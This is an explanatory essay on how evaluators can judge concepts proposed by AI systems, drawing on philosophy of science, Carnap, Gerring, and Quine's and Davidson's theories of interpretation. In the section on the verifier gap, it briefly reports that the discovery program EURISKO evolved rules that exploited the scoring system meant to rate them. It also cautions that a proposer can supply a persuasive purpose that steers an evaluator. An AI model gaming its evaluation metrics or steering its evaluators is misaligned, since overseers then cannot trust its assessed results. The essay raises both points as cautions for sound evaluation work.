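# How to judge new concepts and ontologies proposed by AI systems

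## What it means for an AI to propose a new concept

An AI system proposes a new concept when it offers a way of grouping or describing things that a subject's existing vocabulary lacks. The proposal may be a single term or a set of categories. People usually evaluate AI output by comparing it with something they already accept, as when they check a diagnosis against a biopsy result or a translation against a professional's version. They can't check a new concept this way, because no textbook contains it and no expert has labelled cases with it. The person, group or model judging the concept (the evaluator) has to decide by other means whether the system that proposed it (the proposer) has found something that fits the subject.

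### Concepts, ontologies and adequacy

A concept is a way of grouping or describing things that someone can apply to new cases. A person who has the concept "leftovers" can open a stranger's refrigerator and recognize that the half-eaten lasagne is leftovers and the raw chicken is not. A list of the dishes in one refrigerator is not a concept, because it can't be used to classify the food in another.

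An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations used to describe a subject. A recipe for lasagne has ingredients and steps as its kinds, weights and oven temperatures as properties, and "comes before" as a relation. The nutrition label on a packaged lasagne uses a different ontology, with fats, sugars and salt per portion and no steps, but both describe the dish correctly.

Concepts usually depend on other concepts. "Weekend" makes sense only to someone who also understands "week" and "working day". A conceptual scheme is a connected system of concepts that a speaker or a model uses to describe the world. An AI system with an unfamiliar scheme may be able to explain one new term only by using other new terms.

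A reference standard is an accepted answer, label or test that an evaluator can use to mark a proposal right or wrong, such as the answer key to a driving-theory exam. Without one, the evaluator has to judge a concept's adequacy, meaning how well it fits its subject and serves the purpose it is being judged for. "Weed" is an adequate concept for a gardener, who needs to know what to pull up, but a poor one for a botanist, because weeds have little in common except that they grow where people do not want them.

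### Why a proof or a prediction certifies only the claim

A concept such as "leftovers" is neither true nor false, because it asserts nothing, unlike a statement such as "This lasagne is from Tuesday." *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) lists several things people do with concepts, including learning them from experience, comparing them by similarity, and revising them in response to new evidence. For example, the International Astronomical Union revised the concept of a planet in 2006 by adopting a definition that excludes Pluto. Pluto itself had not changed. The debate was about the old concept's adequacy, meaning whether it was still a useful grouping for astronomy after the discovery of other bodies similar in size to Pluto.

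A claim can pass every test even if its concepts are not useful. Suppose someone coins the word "sevener" for a person whose surname has seven letters. The claim that every sevener needs oxygen is true, follows from the fact that all people need oxygen, and will never lead to a false prediction. But it gives us no reason to classify people by the length of their surnames.

Successful prediction is somewhat better evidence for a concept when the prediction depends on that concept, but it still doesn't rule out rival concepts. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well enough to last for more than a thousand years. It used epicycles, small circles that each planet supposedly followed as it travelled round a larger one. The epicycles captured the effect of the Earth's own motion on what observers see, but astronomers dropped them once they had a better way to describe that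 effect.

In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations, one of them the body behind Lean, declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. The theorem is therefore proved, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read through the proof's 17 million lines of code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

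Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, but it accepts any well-formed definition, however pointless. Nobody had read the code by the end of November, so nobody knew whether the proof contained a new concept worth keeping. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Even under a less demanding definition of proof, checking a result is different from understanding it. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants more credit for the later stage at which a result gets its "right proof rather than its first proof". Finding better definitions is often a large part of that stage.

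### Three forms of proposal

Some AI systems state the concepts they propose in words. In *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, Wang and Buehler (2026) describe an AI system called Builder/Breaker that models how flexible the different parts of a protein are. It found a relation they call "mode-conditioned compliance". Compliance is how readily a part gives way under a load. Modes are the patterns in which the whole molecule can vibrate, and the slow ones move large stretches of it together. The concept relates each part's flexibility to the combination of its overall compliance and how strongly it takes part in these slow movements. An evaluator given such a definition can test it on another protein and dispute it.

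A category that comes from sorting data gives the evaluator only a list of members, without a rule that explains why they belong together. For example, a clustering program might compare a hospital's patients by their blood results and return five groups, one of which matches no known diagnosis. The evaluator can see exactly who is in that group, but a slightly different measure of similarity might have put some of those patients elsewhere.

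The most awkward form is an unnamed direction or variable inside a model. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular weighted sum of the numbers, and it may rise and fall with some feature of the inputs. Ho (2026) describes astronomical models that learned the underlying properties of cosmic objects from thirty-nine ways of observing them. Such a learned variable can score every object, including new ones, even though no word exists for what the score measures. Strictly speaking, the model has proposed nothing, because it is a researcher who picks out the variable and asks whether it deserves a name, as researchers did with chess concepts inside the program AlphaZero.

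An unnamed variable is not necessarily a new concept. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that language models rebuild familiar human concepts to encode text efficiently. An evaluator could therefore spend weeks interpreting an unlabelled direction in a model's activations that represents a concept people already have, such as the past tense.

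### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

In their July 2026 position paper *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang separate the difficulty of producing new concepts from the difficulty of judging them. They use "primitives" to mean the basic units in which a system describes its problems and candidate solutions.

Their vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new primitives and making them stable, as opposed to recombining old ones. In their thought experiment, a model that has never encountered mathematics is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number on its own and keep it for later use. Keeping it is part of the difficulty, because a model may find a helpful abstraction during a task and lose it when the task ends. They also see training data as an obstacle, since nearly all of it shows people using finished concepts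 such as "eigenvalue" or "entropy", and very little shows someone needing a concept they didn't yet have. A new concept doesn't require a new word, because a system can also give an old word a new and stable meaning. But they do require the concept to be useful across a whole family of problems, a condition they express in terms of the length of the descriptions it makes possible.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value may show only after people or machines have used it. Cao and Yang find two different problems here, and the difference greatly affects what an evaluator can do.

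One problem is slow verification. A drug candidate may need years of clinical trials, even though the people who design a trial can write down, before the first patient arrives, what result would count as success. Faster laboratories would help, and so would a model that predicts the final outcome from early data.

In the deeper case, the standard depends on the new concept, so speed doesn't help. The tasks that would show the concept's worth may be impossible to state in the current vocabulary. One of Cao and Yang's examples, "gene", shows the difficulty. When the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word in 1909, a critic could ask whether it helped organize the results of breeding experiments, but not whether it would help locate a mutation in a DNA sequence, because that question belongs to a biology that developed partly around the gene. Waiting alone would not have produced the later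 tests, because somebody had to work with the concept and build them.

The same history suggests that the gap is not total, since the critic in 1909 had breeding experiments to draw on. Cao and Yang's claim is about the *full* value of a concept, part of which arises only later. For the part that can be tested now, they suggest substitutes that are easy to measure, such as better predictions on unseen data. Evaluators should correct these substitutes whenever real outcomes come in. They also warn that a system can exploit a substitute. EURISKO, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, and some of the rules ended up exploiting the scoring system that was supposed to rate them.

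### Do AI systems invent concepts at all?

Answers to this question go out of date quickly. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* identified no conceptual discovery by a language model comparable to August Kekulé's idea that benzene is a ring. That was a fair assessment at the time, but it is now dated, and the arguments made in 2026 are more specific.

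The most sweeping denial comes from the sociologist of science Harry Collins. *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, which he published in September 2026, argues that frontier science needs a community that can invent language for problems nobody foresaw. Its introduction says that without involvement in such a community AI can "never" make a genuine discovery. The argument builds on *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, March 2026). Collins had earlier asked gravitational-wave physicists why they would not follow up a competently written fringe paper. Their reasons included its style, the unfamiliar journal and author, and its resemblance to past attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne trace such judgments to tacit knowledge that specialists build up largely in conversation. They argue that a science takes shape in those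 conversations, and that the written record, from which language models learn, comes later.

The argument identifies something that language models lack, but it does not show that coining a useful term requires it. The "never" also goes further than the March paper, which says that unforeseeable developments could defeat its arguments. Collins makes a better point about data. BACON, a 1980s program, seemed to rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it worked on figures that already fitted those laws. People had first decided what to count as data, and many concepts come from making such decisions.

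Cao and Yang make a narrower claim. They wrote in July 2026 that "no current system" invents a concept like number unprompted. They allow for bounded exceptions such as DreamCoder, a program-writing system that saves recurring fragments of its own solutions as reusable functions and uses them to solve later tasks, but only inside a formal language and on tasks that people supply. They place no system at the top of their four-level ladder of autonomy. King (2026) made a similar point in August in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calling the invention of concepts that designers did not specify an unresolved challenge. In June, Jimenez and colleagues had assigned the creation of new conceptual frames to humans. These are expert readings of much the same record, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

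Wang and Buehler take the opposing view in a paper dated 31 May 2026. They define search as looking for better answers within a fixed vocabulary and discovery as changing the vocabulary, and they offer a formal test to distinguish the two. By that test, they count mode-conditioned compliance as a newly admitted type of interaction. But compliance and vibrational modes are both standard ideas in mechanics, and the researchers chose the rule the system uses to accept revisions. Cao and Yang would probably put Builder/Breaker on the same level as DreamCoder. If so, the two pairs of researchers disagree more about how novel a concept must be to count as invented than about what the system did.

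Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, is a reason for caution about such claims. It appeared to invent one mathematical concept after another by making small changes to short programs. According to a later reflection that Cao and Yang recount, much of this success came from the programming language. Random changes in that language often happened to produce meaningful mathematics, so a good part of the concepts came from the designers' notation.

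More recent successes are less relevant to whether AI can invent concepts than their size suggests. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) reports that an AI system identified a previously unknown physical mechanism in April and confirmed it by experiment, but such a discovery need not involve a new vocabulary. In October an OpenAI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full one. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it needed none and uncovered hidden connections between old ones. The proof is therefore no evidence that AI invents concepts. It also shows that experts can be wrong about where a new concept is necessary, which is a reason to be more cautious about concluding that AI can't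 invent concepts because there are no examples of it doing so.

The pattern fits a diagnosis that Gangloff (2026) made two months earlier in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. Gangloff observed that AI's best-known results in mathematics were mostly examples and constructions of a kind already named in the problem. Alan Turing, by contrast, first had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following a rulebook. Gangloff suspects that current systems cannot take that step, but calls this explanation a conjecture. The Riemann proof of November may support or overturn it once people can read the argument. In the cases documented so far, systems extend their vocabulary inside domains, and under tests, that people set up, though nothing in the record shows that they couldn't do so without that setup.

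*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (November 2026) proposes a more direct experiment: training communities of AI systems only on the mathematics available before some cut-off, then comparing the concepts they form with those in the historical record. A community might arrive at group theory again, in which case evaluators could use the existing theory as a reference standard. But functions might turn out to be a peculiarity of human practice, and if a community used something unfamiliar in their place, evaluators would have to judge the replacement without such a standard.

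## Deciding what the concept should be judged by

Before judging whether a concept fits its subject, an evaluator has to decide what "fits" means. Realists say that a good concept matches a division that exists whether or not anybody describes it. Pragmatists say that a good concept serves a purpose, and pluralists add that different purposes may call for different concepts of the same things. The choice can change the verdict, because a concept can meet either the realist or the pragmatist standard without meeting the other.

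### Matching a division in the world

The philosopher David Lewis defended realism with an argument about similarity. If every set of things, however odd, has a property that its members share, then a stapler and a raccoon, to use Pérez Carballo's example in *Conceptual Evaluation*, have endlessly many properties in common, just as two peas in a pod do. But the peas are obviously more alike. Lewis concluded that only a small class of properties, which he called natural, makes things genuinely similar. Theodore Sider, who developed the idea further, thinks that inquiry aims at beliefs in natural terms as well as at true beliefs. On his view, someone who described the world correctly but with artificial categories, such as Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", would still get something wrong.

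Lewis's version suits physics better than medicine. He took the perfectly natural properties to be the fundamental ones, and he suggested ranking other properties by how simply they can be defined in fundamental terms. Pérez Carballo points out that this would, oddly, make "pain in carbon-based beings" a better concept than "pain". A definition of pain would have to list every kind of body that can be in pain, and the narrower concept needs a shorter list.

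Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds is more useful to most evaluators. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that a causal mechanism keeps together. Metals shine, conduct heat and electricity, and bend without breaking, all because some of their electrons move freely, so a discovery about copper is a reasonable guide to silver. Boyd's theory is the best argument for realism because it explains why some concepts support predictions about new cases and others don't. Suppose a clustering program groups some undiagnosed patients together, and a doctor then discovers that they all lack the same enzyme. The doctor now has a reason to expect that a drug that helps one of them will help the rest.

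On Boyd's account, a concept fails if no mechanism connects the things it groups, or if the mechanism connects them just as closely to things it leaves out. For mineralogists, "jade" fails in the first way because it covers two minerals with different chemical compositions. An evaluator can't just count shared properties instead of looking for a mechanism. *Natural kinds and concepts* argues that such a count gives only a sliding scale between arbitrary and natural kinds, and ignores what scientists use the kind for.

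### Serving a purpose

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap distinguished between questions that people ask within a system of concepts, which he called a linguistic framework, and the question of whether to adopt the system. Whether the first of May is a Friday has a correct answer within our calendar, but whether to have a seven-day week is a practical decision, which people should make by considering how convenient and fruitful the system is. Goodman took a similar view of categories in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978). He thought that a set of categories can be right or wrong but not true or false, and that whether it is right depends on how well it works alongside people's other practices and beliefs. Several sets might be right at once, though he denied that every set is.

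The best evidence for this view comes from the sciences. Biologists can agree on all the facts about a group of animals and still need different ways of dividing it into species. Pérez Carballo cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who identified nine species concepts, each best suited to a particular kind of explanation. Chemists classify atoms by number of protons rather than weight because they want to explain reactions such as combustion, which weight affects little. Engineers who enrich uranium in centrifuges care about weight because they need to separate atoms that a chemist counts as the same element.

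In *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts*, Brigandt (2006) argues that a scientific concept consists of what it refers to, the inferences it supports and the goal for which scientists use it. The goal of the classical gene concept, for example, was to explain patterns of inheritance. If Brigandt is right, a cluster of patients or an unnamed variable inside a model is an incomplete proposal, because it comes without a goal and the evaluator has to supply one.

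For a pragmatist, a concept fails if it serves its stated purpose worse than an available alternative. This test is strict because how well a concept serves a purpose is not a matter of opinion. The London Underground map, for example, distorts distances in a way that suits passengers but misleads walkers. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, defends a position of this sort, which is pluralist about concepts without being relativist.

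### Where the two views give different verdicts

Engineers can measure the hardness of steel by pressing a ball into its surface or by testing how well it resists abrasion, and the two tests can rank the same pieces differently. Pérez Carballo quotes a reference work on materials, according to which there is probably no such property as hardness, only a convenient test. If an AI system proposed the concept today, a strict realist would reject it or split it into one concept for each test. A pragmatist would keep it, because engineers rely on it together with related concepts such as "solid" and "rigid". Pérez Carballo adds that splitting it would leave unexplained why it is so useful to move between the tests under a single name.

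Realists and pragmatists can also disagree in the opposite direction. A concept might match a perfectly natural property but never help explain anything that needs explaining. A realist would accept that concept, while a pragmatist would reject it, at least until someone found a use for it. What needs explaining depends partly on what people already know and expect. For example, people would ask why three sisters won all three prizes in a raffle, but not why three strangers did.

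These cases are part of Pérez Carballo's argument against the view that concepts are better simply because they correspond to more natural properties. He is interested in epistemic evaluation, meaning how well a concept helps people form accurate, explanatory and fruitful theories. His most relevant objection for AI proposals concerns mathematics. A two-player game is determined if one player has a strategy that guarantees a win. This concept is very fruitful because it turned out to connect two distant branches of set theory, but no causal mechanism explains its fruitfulness in the way that free electrons explain why the concept of a metal is fruitful. An evaluator therefore can't use Boyd's test on a new mathematical concept. Pérez Carballo admits that his objections are not decisive and that he has no alternative theory to offer.

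The debate about Pluto suggests a middle position between the two views. *Pluto and the Platypus* argues that astronomers decided, rather than discovered, that Pluto isn't a planet, but that the decision wasn't arbitrary because there are norms for classifying well. Brusse (2015), in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage*, argues that the single word "planet" covers at least two concepts, each with its own scientific use. If so, whether "planet" is adequate depends on which use is meant.

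An evaluator doesn't have to settle the philosophical question, because the two views largely agree about evidence. Pérez Carballo accepts that a concept's fruitfulness may be evidence that it corresponds to something natural. The realist also expects that a concept that matches a real division should remain useful for questions nobody had in mind when they adopted it. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called a classification artificial "when we cannot do more with it than we first intended". So an evaluator can start with a stated purpose, as the pragmatist recommends, and treat success at other purposes as evidence for the realist's stronger claim that the concept matches a real division.

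### Carnap's four conditions

Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a similar but more useful one. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, examines the four conditions that he set for doing this well:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** the new concept has explicit rules of use, which connect it to other scientific concepts.
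- **Fruitfulness:** it allows people to make many general statements.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three conditions permit.

Carnap was willing to sacrifice much of a new concept's similarity to the everyday one. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals because they live in water. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life. These animals have much more in common, so zoologists can say more about all of them at once. People likewise came to trust temperature over their sense of warmth. A room may feel warmer to someone who comes in from the cold than it did when they came in earlier from an overheated room. If the thermometer shows no change, people now say that the feeling was mistaken.

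The similarity condition assumes there is an older concept to compare the new one with. Wang and Buehler's "mode-conditioned compliance" has an obvious predecessor in ordinary compliance, but a group of patients who match no known diagnosis has none. A low similarity score would penalize that group merely for being new, so in such cases it is better to leave the condition out and say so.

Österblom's discussion suggests a partial substitute. He agrees with the philosopher Georg Brun that similarity should generally concern the purposes of the two concepts, not the cases they cover. A new concept may well serve an old purpose. For example, doctors wanted to know which patients would get worse long before anyone ran a clustering program, so they can compare the group of patients the program finds with whatever they used before.

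### Gerring's criteria and concept utility

*What Makes a Concept Good?* (Gerring, 1999) proposes eight criteria for social science concepts. Familiarity is how well a term and its definition agree with established usage. Resonance is how catchy the term is, and parsimony is how short the term and its definition are. Coherence requires the defining attributes to have something to do with each other, which counts against Gerring's example of a curly-headed head of state. Differentiation is how easily people can tell the concept's instances from similar things. Depth is how many properties the instances share beyond those in the definition. The American South is a deeper concept than the American West because historians can name more things that the southern states have in common. Theoretical utility is the concept's value to a wider theory, and field utility is its effect on neighbouring concepts.

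Gerring weighs these criteria against each other rather than requiring a concept to pass each one. Improving a concept in one respect often makes it worse in another, so he always compares it with the alternatives. For example, "ideology" is short and catchy but has dozens of possible attributes, some of which contradict each other, while "belief-system" is easier to define but clumsier to use.

A new concept is likely to do badly on familiarity, since Gerring calls coining a word the greatest violation of that criterion. This is usually a reason to look for a better name, not to reject the concept. Resonance also concerns the name, and it deserves little weight when the proposer is a language model, which can quickly produce many catchy names. Field utility is more helpful because it doesn't require a predecessor. Gerring observes that even an entirely new concept has to be defined in terms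 of existing ones, which changes them. An evaluator can ask whether the proposal makes the neighbouring concepts clearer or takes away cases that they handled well.

Later work has not produced a standard list. Howie and Bagnall (2020), in *A Criterial Framework for Concept Evaluation in Social Practice and Scholarship*, offer another eight criteria for judging whether a concept is adequate for a given task. *Concepts in Context* (2024) says it remains unclear how political scientists should choose between rival definitions, and suggests using the surrounding theory as a constraint. This constraint works less well if an AI system proposed the theory as well as the concept.

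The philosophers Paul Egré and Cathal O'Madagain have tried to make one of the trade-offs precise. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes their account of concept utility as balancing the number of properties in a definition against the breadth of what it covers. "Food" covers everything in a refrigerator but gives little information about any of it, while "Tuesday's half-eaten lasagne" gives a lot of information about one dish. "Leftovers" does reasonably well on both counts, since it covers many dishes and implies that they are cooked and need eating soon. But any measure of how alike things are depends on which features count, and a cook and a nutritionist would choose different ones, so an evaluator using the formula still needs to state a purpose.

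### A worksheet for judging definitions

In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a worksheet based on ideas from Gerring, Egré and O'Madagain, and others. They designed it for turning a broad concept such as "fairness" into an explicit definition before measuring it, a step people often skip when they evaluate AI systems. The evaluator answers a few questions about each of six attributes and then gives a score from 1 to 5.

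| Attribute | What the evaluator asks | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Does every component have an unambiguous definition? | Complete, consistent definitions that non-experts can easily understand |
| Operationalizability | Do the components correspond to things people can observe? | Wording precise enough to turn into a dataset, annotation tool or metric |
| Granularity | Does the definition separate cases that need separate analysis? | Explicit boundaries that show what the concept includes and excludes |
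| Provenance | Why does the definition have these components, and are its sources real? | Strong grounding in existing theory and a well-documented literature review |
| Completeness | What does it cover that rival definitions miss, and the reverse? | Comparison with several rivals and a full understanding of the differences |
| Salience | Does it meet the needs of the people it concerns? | A close match to its context of use and to those people's requirements |

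The researchers tried the worksheet on two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (the empathy that people perceive in an AI system's replies). For each concept, OpenAI's model o3 produced one definition from a single prompt and another through a longer process in which several AI agents reviewed literature, simulated a panel of experts and revised drafts. The researchers also converted a published account of each concept into the same format. One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring all three versions.

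The AI definitions scored at least as high as the published accounts in eleven of twelve comparisons on clarity, operationalizability and granularity. This doesn't show that the AI definitions were better, since the published accounts weren't written with these criteria in mind. Many of the scores were also low. For example, all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got 1 out of 5 for clarity. For digital empathy, the definition from the single prompt scored 4 on clarity and the one from the longer process scored 1. The main advantage of the longer process was that it left a record of its decisions, but the log of each simulated discussion ran to more than a hundred pages, too long for the experts to check thoroughly.

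The most common fault in the AI definitions was inconsistency. In one case, the definition of a target group listed protected characteristics, but some were missing from the categories annotators could choose. In another, the definition of emotional support included a search for phrases such as "here for you", which is easy to apply but does little to explain what emotional support is. An evaluator can find such faults without a reference standard by comparing the parts of a proposal with each other.

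The evidence is thin because the study used only two raters, both co-authors, and didn't test whether better scores lead to better measurements. The study also concerned existing concepts, and the worksheet can score new ones too high or too low. "Sevener", which groups people by surname length, would get top marks for clarity, operationalizability and granularity, while a valuable concept without roots in existing theory would lose marks for provenance. The worksheet is best at showing whether a concept is clear enough to test. The evaluator still needs a criterion such as Carnap's fruitfulness to judge whether the concept is worth having.

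### One disease, two purposes

The purpose of a definition influences how people define flu. Doctors can define it as an infection with an influenza virus, or by its symptoms, for instance as a fever of at least 38°C with a cough that began in the last ten days. Health agencies use a symptom-based definition for surveillance.

Suppose an evaluator scores both definitions from 1 to 5 on Carnap's conditions, once for each of two purposes. In the first, a doctor has to decide who should get an antiviral drug that works only on influenza viruses. In the second, a health agency wants to notice outbreaks of respiratory illness early, whatever the cause. The scores below are illustrative.

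| Condition | Virus definition, choosing a drug | Symptom definition, choosing a drug | Virus definition, noticing an outbreak | Symptom definition, noticing an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Exactness | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fruitfulness | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

The symptom definition is closer to what most people mean by flu. It is less exact, because two nurses may disagree about a patient who took paracetamol an hour before the temperature reading. These scores are the same for both purposes, and only fruitfulness differs. The doctor can use the virus definition to identify which patients the drug can help. But if a new virus starts to spread, the people who catch it will test negative for influenza, and only the symptom definition will show that unusually many people are ill.

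Boyd would have good reason to prefer the virus definition, since it names the cause of the symptoms. It still comes second for noticing outbreaks, but the margin is narrow and depends on the weights. If the evaluator counts exactness twice, the virus definition wins 19 to 18.

An evaluator can accept more than one concept, each for a different purpose. The introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, lists four responses to a defective concept: living with it, abandoning it, improving it, or replacing it for certain purposes. Health agencies have in effect done the last of these by keeping "influenza" for the infection and using "influenza-like illness" for the symptoms.

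### Writing the standard down first

Changing the purpose or the weights can reverse a ranking, so evaluators should write both down before they see the proposal. Almost any concept has some use. Even "sevener" would help a printer whose forms have seven boxes for the surname. An evaluator who sees the concept first can choose a purpose that suits it, often without noticing, and an AI system can make this easier by supplying a persuasive purpose with the concept.

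A usable record needs only a few lines, covering what the concept is for, which existing concept or method it has to beat, which criteria matter and how much, and what result would count as failure. For the undiagnosed patients, the requirement might be that the grouping predicts who will return to hospital within a month better than the doctors' current risk score does. The record should also include who chose the purpose. Stokhof asks who has the authority to set norms for concepts, and here a hospital manager and a patient might well want the grouping for different things.

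A drawback of the rule is that nobody can write down in advance the kind of later use that Cao and Yang illustrated with "gene". An evaluator who discovers an unexpected use should therefore be free to add it to the record as a new claim with its own date. The evaluator should then test that claim on cases other than the ones that led to it.

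## Working out what the concept means

An evaluator can't apply a standard to a new concept without knowing what the concept means. The proposer's definition may depend on other new terms, and a cluster or an unnamed variable has no definition. The evaluator therefore needs an interpretation, which explains in familiar terms what the concept means and when it applies.

Philosophers have worked on an extreme version of this problem since 1960, when W. V. Quine described a linguist who has to translate an unknown language with no dictionary, interpreter or related language to help. He called this radical translation.

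### Quine's linguist and the rabbit

The linguist starts with sentences about things that both people can see. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Waiting for more remarks is a poor test of the guess. Suppose three of the speaker's sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker says only one at a time, so the linguist never finds out that "Animal" would also have been correct when the rabbit ran past. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

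To do that, the linguist has to recognize agreement, but can't rely on gestures such as nodding, which mean different things in different places. Suppose the speaker always answers "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks and see which word usually follows. That word probably means "yes", because people tend to agree with what they have just said, but the linguist may have to drop this working guess if later steps go badly.

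The linguist also has to check that the rabbit causes the speaker's agreement. Quine imagined a sentence meaning that somebody is away tracking a giraffe. The speaker will agree with it all day, whether or not a rabbit is in view, and disagree with it the next day. To test for this, the linguist can ask, change the scene and ask again. If the answer changes too, the new scene probably prompted it.

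This method works well for whole sentences about visible things, and it also works for a few logical words. For example, a word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence makes speakers who agreed with the sentence disagree, and the reverse. But the method doesn't settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. It could refer to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as a foot still on the rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part.

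The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist had to guess which local expression means "is the same as". If it instead means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about parts will also answer yes. Quine called this problem the inscrutability of reference.

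### Changing what every word refers to

Quine later used proxy functions to generalize the problem. A proxy function pairs each thing with one other thing, its proxy, and no two things share a proxy. Suppose every patient in a hospital wears a wristband. We could reinterpret each patient's name as the name of that patient's wristband, and "has a fever" as true of a wristband when the person wearing it has a fever. "Ms Ito has a fever" is now about a wristband, but it is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

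In general, let *f* be the proxy function. If a name *a* originally referred to *x*, it now refers to *f(x)*. If a predicate *F* was originally true of certain things, it is now true of exactly their proxies. Because no two things share a proxy, *F* is now true of *f(x)* if and only if it was originally true of *x*. So "*a* is *F*" keeps its truth value. The same change works for relations such as "is taller than", and for "all" and "some" if they now range over the proxies. No sentence changes its truth value, so the speaker's agreement and disagreement fit both interpretations equally well.

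An evaluator can usually accept this, because both interpretations sort the cases in the same way. But the difference between a thing and its stages can matter when someone counts them. A hospital might give a clustering program one row of data for each admission. What looks like a group of fifty patients could then be fifty admissions of thirty people, much as "gavagai" could refer to stages of rabbits. The evaluator can settle this by checking what a row stands for, but Quine's linguist can't settle what "gavagai" refers to until they know how to translate "same" and "one".

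### Missing evidence and indeterminacy

People who can't decide between two interpretations often just need more evidence. A linguist who has seen only white rabbits can't tell whether "Gavagai" means "Rabbit" or "White", but could find out by checking whether speakers also use the word for a brown rabbit.

Indeterminacy of translation is a much stronger claim. Quine thought that even if a linguist knew how a speaker would respond to every sentence in every possible situation, two translation manuals could fit all those responses and still translate the same sentence in ways that nobody would call equivalent. Examples are hard to find because the two manuals would have to differ throughout the language. Quine accepted that theories in physics also go beyond their evidence. But he held that even settling on a complete physical theory would leave the choice between manuals open, because no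 physical fact would make one of them correct. Noam Chomsky and others replied that translation faces the same problem as any other science. A more recent reply appeals to natural latents, variables that different observers should be able to recover from different parts of the data.

Without taking a side in this debate, an evaluator can check whether any answer from the proposer, even about a very unusual case, could separate the two interpretations. If one could, the evaluator is only missing evidence and should ask for it. Otherwise, the two interpretations agree on every case and the evaluator can use the simpler one. Quine also thought that translations can differ less when a sentence is closely tied to observation, so a category of blood results should be easier to interpret than a new theoretical term with only indirect ties to observation.

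### Davidson's principle of charity

In 1973 Donald Davidson described a wider task, radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together, because each depends on the other. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" differently from other people. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

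Davidson's evidence is the sentences a speaker holds true, because an interpreter can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before knowing what it means. From this evidence, the interpreter tries to build a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. For example, "Gavagai", said by this speaker at this time, might be true if and only if there is a rabbit nearby. To get started, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption called the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence means crediting the speaker with consistent beliefs, and correspondence means crediting them with beliefs that fit their surroundings.

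Interpreters need charity, which here doesn't mean kindness, because without it they could defend any translation by attributing enough mistakes to the speaker. For instance, they could translate "gavagai" as "teapot" by claiming that the speaker kept mistaking rabbits for teapots. The principle still allows for errors that the interpreter can explain, such as a wrong guess about a distant animal at dusk.

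### Could a whole conceptual scheme be untranslatable?

Davidson used this account to argue that the idea of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. He associated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so such a scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. But then we would need some reason other than translation to call it a language.

Philosophers have suggested that a conceptual scheme organizes the world, or that it fits the evidence. Davidson thinks neither suggestion helps. Organizing a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and a language that organizes the world must also deal with separate things. If we recognize the same things, we can translate a good part of what its speakers say about them.

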